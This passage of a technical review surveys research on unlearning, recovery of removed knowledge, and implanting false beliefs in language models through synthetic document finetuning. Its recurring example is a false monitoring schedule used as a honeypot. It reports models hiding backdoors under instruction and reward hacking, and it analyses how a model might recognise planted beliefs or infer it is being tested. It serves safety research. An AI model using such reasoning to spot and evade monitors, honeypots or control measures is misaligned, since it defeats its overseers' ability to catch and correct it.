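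Filtering the new text would slow this down. If the filter catches a share $r$ of the relevant text, the number of days before the model meets 300 million relevant tokens is

$$\frac{300{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000\times(1-r)}=\frac{300}{1-r}.$$

A filter that catches 90% extends the period to about eight years, and one that catches 99% to about 82.

The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is loose. The text in that experiment was entirely about the subject and came from the papers behind the test questions. In the illustration, the relevant text is mixed with 999 times as much material on other subjects. Training on that material also changes the weights and may cause the model to forget some of what it learns about the subject. The experiment also used a single, fairly small model size, and a larger model might learn more from each document. The filtered models were still resistant when the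 experiment ended, so 300 million tokens is not a threshold at which knowledge returns.

The number of tokens is also a poor measure of what a model learns, as SEAL's results with the same passages show. A model would learn much less virology from 300 million tokens of news stories that mention viruses than from 300 million tokens of research papers.

For an unlearned model, the calculation hardly matters, since Łucki and colleagues restored most of the knowledge with ten harmless examples.

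### Countermeasures and their costs

Filtering every update takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for their models, which trained on 550 billion tokens, in about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. At that rate, filtering a billion new tokens each day would take about four minutes. Keeping the filter current takes more work, because the terms that identify a subject change as the field does. The developer also has to filter customers' finetuning data and the model's own writing, and the model misses any legitimate new research that the filter removes. Filtering also doesn't prevent training on unrelated text from reviving knowledge that an unlearned model still holds.

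A developer can instead try to make unlearning withstand later training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty during unlearning that is meant to limit how much later finetuning undoes it. Using just one unrelated dataset, of school maths problems, they made the model more resistant to finetuning on all six tasks. The table compares their method, ILU, with others on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. LAT disturbs the model's activations during unlearning, and TAR simulates attempts to retrain the model.

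| Method | Biology accuracy after unlearning | Average during later finetuning | Time to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 27% | 39% | 15 minutes |
| LAT | 28% | 36% | 21 minutes |
| NPO with ILU | 27% | 30% | 2 hours |
| TAR | 28% | 30% | 5 days |

ILU gave less protection against training on the removed subject itself. After one pass over 60 examples from the forget set, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32% to 46% with RMU and ILU, compared with 64% for RMU alone.

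A defence can also appear to work because it has made the model worse at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues showed this with a method that simulates retraining before the model is released. They let a copy of the model relearn the removed facts and recorded how its weights changed. They then applied the same change to the model they were defending and trained it to keep the facts suppressed while otherwise behaving like a reference model. If the reference was the model before the recorded change, this training also taught the defended model to cancel the effects of ordinary learning. At its strongest setting, this version cut the recovery score after retraining on a tenth of the forget set from 45 to 10, but it also lowered the accuracy the model could later reach on news classification from 82% to 74%. When they applied the recorded change to the reference too, the recovery score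 still fell to 11, but news accuracy rose to 85%.

Developers could also repeat the removal after each update, but the damage to other knowledge can accumulate. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), four successive removals with the SimNPO method reduced the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep by 37%. Adding a term to the training objective to separate this knowledge from the knowledge being removed cut the drop to 3%, but with the term, the score for forgetting fell by 28% from the first removal to the fourth.

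A developer can sometimes reuse the original removal. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes saving the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, and adding it to each finetuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{finetuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This takes almost no computing power, but it works only while the developer controls the weights, so it can't help once people have downloaded the model. It may also fail if the finetuning taught the model the subject in a new way, because the saved difference was designed to suppress the old knowledge.

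Freezing the weights prevents a model from regaining removed knowledge through further training. However, its knowledge gradually becomes outdated, which matters for programming because libraries and security advice keep changing. A developer can add a search tool to provide current information, but the system could also use it to find the removed knowledge. Freezing the weights doesn't affect saved notes either, so the developer has to inspect them, limit how long they last, or clear them between tasks. Clearing them also deletes useful information about the system's work, which it then has to find again.

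### What a release test covers

A test result applies only to the weights, storage precision, notes and tools the model had when it was tested. The RMU model that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used would have passed a release test with 32% on dangerous biology, but it then averaged 58% while learning unrelated tasks. The first score was accurate, but the later training had changed the weights.

A developer therefore has to test every new version, including quantized copies and customers' finetuned ones. The developer can run multiple-choice questions after each change because they take little compute. These questions can miss hidden knowledge, so an unlearned model also needs a short retraining test to show how easily the knowledge could return. The developer should discard the retrained version afterwards.

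A release test stays informative for longer if the model never learned the subject, because there is no removed knowledge for ordinary updates to restore. The developer still has to know what was in those updates. For the programming model, that means checking whether the training data included code reviews, complaints about rejected changes or the model's own notes, any of which could describe the monitor without naming it.

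## How false beliefs are implanted and how deep they go

Belief implantation trains a model to believe something false, whereas filtering and unlearning aim to leave it without the knowledge. Suppose the company trains its programming model to believe that nobody reviews code changes at weekends, although the monitor runs every day. If the model tried to slip a harmful change past the company, it would do so at a weekend, and the monitor would catch it. But this works only if the model relies on the false belief while planning. A model that repeats the false schedule when asked, but doubts it when a plan depends on it, would look for another way to avoid the monitor.

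### Three methods

Slocum and colleagues tried three methods of implanting the same falsehoods. Each started from a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the falsehood is true. A bare statement of the falsehood would leave too much unspecified. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, either the Earth's year would have a different length or something would have to keep it the same, and the universe context can specify which.

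The simplest method is to state the falsehood in the prompt. The researchers had Claude write 20 sets of instructions, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective. Pasting in the universe context worked less well, as did filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which the model endorsed the falsehood.

Weight editing changes the weights that store a particular fact. AlphaEdit, the version Slocum and colleagues used, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The words "optimal temperature for cake baking" produce a pattern of activations $k$, which the matrix turns into another pattern that leads the model to say 350°F. The edit adds a change $\Delta$ so that

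$$(W+\Delta)\,k\approx v',$$

where $v'$ is a pattern that leads to 450°F.

This method suits single facts better than stories. The researchers had to split each universe context into one-sentence claims and edit them separately. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit cleanly, but it doesn't identify the amendment. Identifying it makes the sentence longer, and $k$ then reflects much of the sentence as well as its subject. Editing many rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

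SDF takes more steps:

1. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the falsehood, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and plans several of each.
2. It writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They finetune the target model to predict all this text except the tags.

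The tags and web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up the subject in unrelated conversations. The model learns to connect the subject with the tag, which ordinary conversations don't contain. The 40,000 documents averaged about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in all, and cost about $80 to generate with a small Anthropic model. The false belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

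The documents didn't have to look authentic. Crediting the claims to famous institutions made no difference, and neither did removing every named person and institution. Documents worked much better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the falsehood directly. That fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that their corrupted biology papers failed because the errors didn't form a coherent picture. Varied documents also helped. A model trained on paraphrases of the universe context instead gave the false answer to direct questions about as often, but applied the falsehood much less in tasks that only indirectly involved it.

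### Which falsehoods take hold

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had already used SDF to implant 12 falsehoods, mainly in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the finetuned models with multiple-choice and open questions, then with a harder test that presented the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely. The models generally gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but belief on the harder test fell steadily as the falsehoods became less plausible.

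The least plausible class of implanted claims included baking cake at 450°F and an inverse-cube law of gravity. After finetuning, Haiku used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when given the true and false accounts together.

Gravity is difficult to falsify because so much else depends on it. For a planet in a circular orbit, the length of the year grows with the distance from the Sun to the power 3/2 under the true law, and with the square of the distance under an inverse-cube law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last

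$$5.2^{3/2}\approx 11.9\ \text{Earth years}\quad\text{or}\quad 5.2^{2}\approx 27\ \text{Earth years}.$$

Jupiter's year actually lasts 11.9 Earth years, so a model that has learned this and Jupiter's distance from the Sun has enough information to refute the falsehood. The same check works with the other planets. A false baking temperature of 450°F contradicts many recipes but little else.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four classes.

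| Class | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's original training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports, but no basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
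| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

The probability the model gave to a false answer before finetuning was a fairly good predictor of how well the falsehood would take hold. On most tests, it explained close to 60% of the variation. The model's own ratings of how plausible the falsehood was were a weaker predictor.

A false monitoring schedule would probably belong to the easiest class to implant, because the programming model has never learned the real one. A falsehood meant to replace knowledge of virology must compete with what the model already knows. Scores for the easiest class need careful interpretation, though, because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which those events hadn't happened. Even the original model often found the false version more likely.

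### Using a falsehood that nobody mentions

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models applied the falsehoods by using practical tasks, questions about consequences, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from general knowledge. In the cake example, they asked for the cost of maintaining a bakery's equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer was consistent with the falsehood or with the truth.

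Models used the falsehoods after either prompting or SDF, but less so in practical tasks when the falsehood was egregious. Weight editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a falsehood without the others. After SDF, the false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

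In another case, the universe context claimed that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked the model to repair a trading program, it built its solution around this false claim and cited the invented economist credited with discovering the habit. The request hadn't named Fibonacci, but it had given a strong hint by mentioning that traders' orders cluster at certain percentage levels.

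Implanting a false belief can also change beliefs that should have stayed the same. *What happens when you train models on false facts* measured changes in related beliefs and in unrelated control beliefs. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but the controls changed too. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the controls were more stable, but the related beliefs didn't always change much. A company that gave its model a false review schedule would therefore need to check whether the model's beliefs about other schedules had changed.

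### Arguing with the model

Beliefs implanted by SDF withstood challenges better than beliefs implanted by prompting. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the falsehood. In a third test, Claude argued with it over four turns and pointed out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the falsehood, while SDF models mostly kept it, and many tried to persuade Claude using details from the universe context.

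Egregious falsehoods were the exception. The model that used the inverse-cube law in physics problems could still pick it out as the error when asked to criticise a text.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in implanted falsehoods either. The researchers implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it examine its knowledge for contradictions. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, including asking for up to 30 steps and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. In one case the model considered both baking temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice, and still settled on 450°F.

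The model switched between the implanted falsehood and the truth while reasoning in at most 10% of cases for any class of falsehood. When it did switch, it usually moved toward the truth on egregious falsehoods and toward the falsehood on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question what they firmly believe.

The longest reasoning in these tests was about 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. The model also had no new information. The results are therefore weak evidence about an agent that can investigate for hours, look things up and run tests.

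### Larger models and models told about SDF

Implantation would soon stop being useful if larger models resisted it, but so far they don't seem to. Slocum and colleagues implanted six falsehoods in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and belief stayed level or rose with size. It also rose across OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which they trained on invented conversations because OpenAI's service didn't accept plain documents. Wang and colleagues found roughly constant belief in egregious falsehoods across three Claude models of increasing ability. Larger models may learn more from the same documents.

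Slocum and colleagues refined their method on Llama 3.3 70B, which also gave the best results, so the method may work less well on other models without further adjustment. Some other models scored about 20% lower on two tests.

They also tried telling models about the technique. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post by Wang and colleagues before implanting the falsehoods. For another set, they put the post in the prompt after implantation. Neither reduced the models' belief in the falsehoods. But information about a technique doesn't identify which of a model's beliefs came from it.

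The researchers then labelled the training documents as false. One label said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another said the same and listed the false claims. The labels weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little effect on belief in other falsehoods, even though the models could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Either the models didn't use that ability during training, or using it didn't stop them from learning the content.

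### What the activations show

Behaviour is only indirect evidence of belief, so researchers also look for signs of it in a model's activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates from the activations $h$ whether the model represents a statement as true:

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training chooses the direction $w$ and the number $b$ so that true statements score high and false ones low.

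Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted falsehoods. Except for the egregious ones, the probe mostly classified the falsehoods as true and the corresponding truths as false, whether the falsehoods were implanted by prompting or by synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Since the prompted models often abandoned the same falsehoods when challenged, this probe result isn't enough to show that a model believes a falsehood.

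The researchers then tried a stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts on which they hadn't trained the model. They trained a new probe on statements about 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. While the ordinary probe had used a direction that separates true from false in general knowledge, the new probe could use any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from the truths, provided it also worked on a new fact.

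The stricter probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The model seems to represent the missed falsehoods much as it represents truths, at least as far as a linear probe can detect.

The model may still believe a falsehood that the probe detects. Activations reflect many things besides truth, including a statement's topic and style. A person may likewise remember which facts came from a textbook and which from a friend, and believe all of them. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their probes relied partly on signs of hypothetical scenarios and on how normal a text was. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have picked up their style. The researchers included implanted true facts to prevent this. Without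 them, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events.

The same quirk affected the models' descriptions of themselves. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, they often revealed the implanted one. Models trained without the tags or web pages could sometimes name the subject of their finetuning when told that it was false. They named it about as often when told that it was true, so they were picking out a subject that came to mind unusually easily rather than detecting a falsehood. Adding the tags and web pages removed nearly all of this ability.

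### Trials in unlearning and detection

Wang and colleagues also tried SDF on two safety problems. In the first, they taught Haiku false information about four dangerous topics, including how to make a poison and a firebomb. They then jailbroke the finetuned models with a prompt containing 400 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the models almost always gave the false instructions.

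At least one answer was obviously false, since it listed orange juice and crushed mint leaves as ingredients for a firebomb. Wang and colleagues ask whether users could find the truth by comparing answers, or whether a model with tools could still help them. The finetuning also seems to have weakened the model's refusals slightly. Its score on a standard safety test fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and an automated jailbreak that had failed on the original Haiku succeeded on the finetuned versions, although they still gave the false information. The trial didn't include retraining the models, so the correct information may still have been in the weights.

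In the other trial, a honeypot, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide backdoors (means of secret access) in the code it wrote for users. They also implanted the belief that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments, which would show a real reviewer where to look.

The model did this even though it almost always rejected the falsehood when it saw the true account beside it. A honeypot may therefore need only a fairly shallow belief, as long as the model acts on it at the right moment. But stating the falsehood in the prompt also worked, so SDF wasn't necessary here. The model was also following an instruction to misbehave. A model with its own reasons to hide backdoors might think more carefully about whether the comments would protect it.

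### One model for many falsehoods

SDF needs a new round of finetuning for each set of falsehoods, which makes it expensive to try many of them in a safety test. Sutradhar and Roger avoided this by training one model to take facts from a marked part of its prompt. In training, each document came after the false fact it assumed, and the model learned to predict only the document. They also included documents with true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the markers as a sign of falsehood. To preserve its normal behaviour, they added ordinary instructions to the training data.

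A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts that were outside the training set but came from the same generator, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On facts from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

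Some of the models made up details to defend the falsehoods. One had a prompt stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked about Apple's own account, that the company began in Cupertino in 1976, it made up a 2006 rebranding to explain the conflict.

The beliefs were still weaker when challenged than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, the researchers told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the false claim. The model held on to the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded the model for using the claim without citing the prompt raised the rate to 55%.

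This method may work less well on larger models. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on the supplied facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time. It had mostly learned to follow the marked text. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that more capable models may be harder to convince because they have stronger prior beliefs and are better at noticing conflicts.

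The method did less damage than ordinary SDF to models' ability to recognize invented things as fictional. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.8% chance of being real. That rose to 12% with the new method and 34% after ordinary SDF, even though each SDF model had learned only one falsehood. Training a model to accept a confident account of something untrue may make it more credulous in general.

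### Believing and pretending

Critics of belief implantation object that a model may be playing a role, giving the answers it has learned its trainers want while some other part of its processing still represents the documents as fake. Some evidence supports this objection. The original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as highly artificial, and the honeypot model acted on a claim that it rejected when asked to compare accounts.

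Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with pretending. When they told an ordinary model to pretend that a falsehood was true, it answered as if it were, but its apparent belief dropped when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. They also finetuned a model on conversations in which its instructions said that the facts were false and that it must pretend otherwise. Once they removed those instructions, the model no longer endorsed the falsehoods. The finetuning had apparently taught it to pretend when instructed, without changing what it said otherwise.

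SDF models behaved differently in both respects, so they weren't pretending in the way these models were. That doesn't rule out a model that pretends without instruction and continues when told to stop. Such a model could pass every behavioural test in these studies. Scoring can also make belief look firmer than it is. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers, so noncommittal answers would hardly affect the result.

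Sutradhar and Roger faced this problem more directly because they rewarded their model for not mentioning its source. They acknowledge that the model may have learned not to mention the source without believing the facts any more than before. To check, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the marked part of the prompt, the original model averaged 0.53 such words. The trained model averaged 0.01, about the same as for true facts.

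The trained model may have stopped flagging these facts as false, but it also seems to have become worse at flagging falsehoods in general. When the researchers put simple false statements in the prompt without the markers, the count was 1.74 for the original model and about 0.3 for the trained ones. Before the extra training on rewards, the count didn't predict which falsehoods the model would defend when challenged. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the model believes a particular fact.

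*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* repeats some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues and calls these measurements the core problem in the field. The right measurement may depend on the purpose. A company that implants a false review schedule in its model mainly needs to know how the model behaves when the model has something to hide, and answers to quiz questions may be a poor guide to that.

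Wang and colleagues suggest a harder test: finetune the model to tell its true beliefs from its implanted ones, then check whether it still fails to do so. A researcher could implant 100 falsehoods, train the model to identify 50 of them, and test it on the other 50. If it succeeded, it must already have had some way to tell them apart. The stricter probe is a weaker version of this test because it trains only a small classifier and leaves the model unchanged. Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments suggest that many implanted beliefs would fail this test, since models they had trained on wrong answers could still recover most of the right ones.

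## Whether a capable system would detect and discard a false belief

A model may have some way to tell its implanted beliefs from its ordinary ones and never use it. In most tests so far, researchers either told the model that something was wrong or asked it directly about the falsehood. A system in ordinary use has to come across the falsehood without such help, and its chances of doing so depend on how many other things the falsehood affects.

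### The argument from linked facts

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that someone who lies about one fact often has to lie about others. In his example, a person falsely claims to have been on a business trip. When a friend asks what the trip was about, the liar says the negotiations are secret. The friend then wants to phone the boss to say thank you, so the liar says the boss is out of the office. The liar tells each new lie to cover for the previous one, but it is also another claim the friend could check.

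Liars get caught because they can't list in advance every fact they would have to change. Yudkowsky imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a certain beach, when the pebble is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough. A person who doesn't know geology can't tell which details will expose the lie. A developer who implants a falsehood has the same problem, because the universe context covers only the consequences its writers thought of. It might explain why the Earth's year stays the same under an inverse-cube law of gravity but leave out Jupiter's year.

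Yudkowsky concedes that many lies are never discovered. A penny on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. In *What is Evidence?*, he explains that an event is evidence about a fact only if it would have happened differently had the fact been different.

Yudkowsky's pebbles also turned out to be less informative than he thought. One commenter objected that electromagnetism holds a pebble together, so a nearly identical pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky had supposed that a geologist could tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble, but he reports a geologist's reply that most driveway pebbles come from beaches.

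### Falsehoods with few consequences

Suppose a falsehood conflicts with $k$ facts that a system could meet in its work, and the system has a chance $c$ of noticing each conflict. If the chances are independent, it notices at least one with probability

$$1-(1-c)^k.$$

If $c$ is 1%, for illustration, the probability is about 5% for a falsehood with five such conflicts and over 99% for one with 500. A false law of gravity is clearly closer to the 500 case, and Dustin Johnson's supposed refusal to join LIV Golf is closer to the five. A model that believes he refused should notice the conflict if it sees his name in LIV results, but a model used for programming has little need to read those results.

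The false review schedule also has few consequences, but the programming model would encounter them in its own work. If the model submits a change on a Saturday and gets a comment within the hour, its belief that nobody reviews code at weekends has led to a wrong prediction. The company can prevent this by having the monitor record what it finds and delaying any response until Monday. A developer can often make its own conduct fit a falsehood about itself, but it can't make the planets move as a false law of gravity predicts.

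### What contrary evidence does to a belief

Suppose a system holds a belief at odds of 99 to 1, and then makes three independent observations that are each five times likelier if the belief is false. Bayes's theorem divides the odds by five for each observation:

$$\frac{99}{1}\times\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^3=\frac{99}{125}\approx 0.8.$$

Odds of about 0.8 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 0.44, so three fairly weak observations are enough to make a nearly certain belief less likely than not. The observations must be independent, because three timestamps from the same faulty clock provide little more evidence than one.

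The result changes if the system has another explanation for what it observes. Suppose each observation has a 10% chance of occurring if the belief is true and a 50% chance if it is false, which keeps the ratio at five. Suppose the system also thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is testing it with planted evidence, in which case every observation would appear whether or not the belief is true. After $n$ observations, the odds in favour of the belief are

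$$99\times\frac{0.95\times0.1^n+0.05}{0.95\times0.5^n+0.05}.$$

| Contrary observations | Credence if a test is impossible | Credence if a test is possible | Probability that it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 96% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% | 81% |
| 3 | 44% | 97% | 96% |
| 5 | 3% | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 99% | over 99.9% |

After the second observation, further contrary evidence makes the system *more* confident of the falsehood, because a long run of such evidence is much more likely in a test than in ordinary life. The system is reasoning correctly. It started out nearly sure of the falsehood, and planted evidence explains its observations better than the truth does. The possibility of a persistent error, such as one caused by a broken instrument, can protect a belief in the same way.

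The system needs evidence that a tester couldn't have planted. Three more observations of the same strength, but from a source it knew nobody could tamper with, would lower its credence from 97% to about 19%.

### The model that would not accept the year

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and its search tool was off. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of tricking it. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that when he offered proof, the model called it fake images and engineered search results. Once he turned on its search tool, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as writing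 that it had "a massive case of temporal shock".

Gemini 3's false belief about the current year was out of date rather than implanted. The evidence is also a single conversation that people shared because it was funny, although Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions users with similar stories, including some about who held political office. Still, few beliefs have as many consequences as the current year, and Gemini 3 held on to this one as long as all the contrary evidence came from one person who might have been lying, but found results from its own search tool harder to dismiss.

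An earlier model resolved the same conflict by giving up a different belief. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes showing the model a security camera picture. The model said the year on the picture was wrong. The user played along and eventually convinced it that he was sending information from the future. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one, and the model accepted that the messages came from the future instead of accepting that its date was wrong.

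Commenters on *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a forum post about this habit, wonder whether it comes from training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a document or web page to take control of a model. Such text often includes strange claims about the model's situation. If the commenters are right, this training could also make a model keep an implanted falsehood when somebody tells it the truth.

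### Contradictions that nothing brings together

A model can contain both a falsehood and the facts that refute it without comparing them. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes to measure how far three egregious falsehoods spread. After training on false baking advice, the probability an 8-billion-parameter model appeared to assign to the falsehood rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the average for related statements went from 0.47 to 0.45. The same post implanted the claim that the results of calculations depend on where they are done. The probability for this claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94. For statements that followed from it, the probability rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and for their negations it fell from 0.54 to 0.28.

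The baking falsehood didn't change the model's related beliefs, so the contradictions could still be found. The falsehood about calculation changed some related beliefs to agree with it, which removes the nearest contradictions but creates new ones with more distantly related beliefs. Firmly held related beliefs weren't protected. Statements that the model had rated as very likely or very unlikely shifted more than those in the middle, perhaps partly because they had more room to move.

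A belief that influences nothing else is hard to detect, because it never produces a failed prediction. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used SDF to implant claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' answers to direct questions about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behavior in practical tasks.

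*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether an implanted belief would affect what a model learned from later training. Models that learn to reward hack, which means cheating on the tests used to score them, sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers hoped to prevent this by first teaching a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They used about 56,000 documents containing 200 million tokens, ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used. The implanted belief didn't stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

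Shallow implants are therefore fairly safe from discovery, but they aren't much use to a developer. Plans based on the false review schedule would make it useful to the company, but they could also reveal that it is false.

Models sometimes bring up an implanted falsehood and reject it. In a discussion of their research on false documents, one researcher describes training Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its written reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The researcher suspects that stronger training might have worked. But a city's destruction would leave so many other traces that a model could hardly overlook their absence.

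### Recognising synthetic text

Machine-written documents often contain patterns that reveal their origin. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that the name "Sarah Chen" once appeared 439,000 times in their synthetic data. They fixed this by giving the model that wrote the documents a list of things to avoid and a set of random names. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post, adds that nothing else in the training data refers to such documents, and argues that models should have little trouble recognising them as fabrications. It cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that models can learn to judge a document's quality and take in its contents accordingly.

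But there is strong evidence that recognising a fabrication doesn't keep a model from learning it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) wrote documents supporting six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded each document with warnings that the story was made up. When they put these documents in the prompt of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, it gave answers consistent with the claims only 15.3% of the time. Finetuning the model on the same documents raised the rate from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% reached by finetuning on documents without warnings.

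Mayne and colleagues tried several ways to remove the effect. It persisted when they put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, and labelling the claims as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, didn't prevent it in a smaller Qwen model. When the documents also described what had really happened, the model still gave the false answer 39.9% of the time. But building the denial into the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced belief to 0% and 7% for the two claims they tested.

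If an explicit warning has so little effect during training, an overused name probably has even less. A model also can't reread its training documents, so it has to judge the claim by what it remembers. But it may remember the name, and a model that has learned how often language models invent a Sarah Chen could doubt a discovery it associates with her.

Developers face a trade-off between making a falsehood hard to recognise and making the model use it. Højmark and Scheurer often found that a model could state the implanted fact when asked but ignored it in the tasks they cared about. To make the model recall the fact more often, they dropped the tags from the finetuning documents and sometimes left out the ordinary web pages too. Slocum and colleagues had included both as precautions, and removing them makes it easier for a model to name the subject of its finetuning.

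### Traces in the activations and knowledge of the method

The same trade-off applies to the traces that finetuning leaves in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found these traces in 20 models with implanted falsehoods. When the researchers amplified the traces in a model trained on false baking advice and asked it for a joke, it produced something like the title page of a baking manual. Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data removed most of the traces, but sometimes the model then learned the falsehood less well. Reading the traces requires a copy of the original model, so outsiders are more likely to do it than the system itself is.

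A system may also know that developers implant beliefs. That knowledge alone didn't help the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on a description of SDF, because they still didn't know which beliefs to doubt. A more capable system could narrow the search by considering which falsehoods would benefit its developer. A belief that nobody reviews code at weekends would be a strong candidate, since developers have little reason to tell a model the truth about when it can misbehave unseen. This is only a possibility so far, since the models in that experiment didn't reason this way.

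### Damage to the sense of what is real

A system that has to judge whether one of its beliefs is fabricated needs a working sense of what fabrications are like, and SDF can damage that sense. Sutradhar and Roger found that their SDF models assigned invented things a much higher probability of being real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this "reality drift". They gave models sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "real". They asked about real things such as penicillin, well-known fictions such as the Millennium Falcon, and things they had made up.

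After ordinary SDF, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance, up from 3%. The training documents were unrelated to either.

Nutter and colleagues think the damage comes from training a model that has already learned to be an assistant. They propose "grafting" instead. A developer trains the *base* model, an earlier version that has only learned to predict text, on the synthetic documents, then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model:

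$$\theta_{\text{grafted}}=\theta_{\text{finished}}+\Delta_{\text{SDF}}.$$

The table shows results for documents about invented models with hidden habits, averaged over four habits. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, in the average probability of being real. A larger gap means the model is better at telling real things from unreal ones.

| Model | Gap between real and made-up things | Gap between real and fictional things | Belief in the things the documents invented |
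|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 87.4 | 84.8 | 25.1% |
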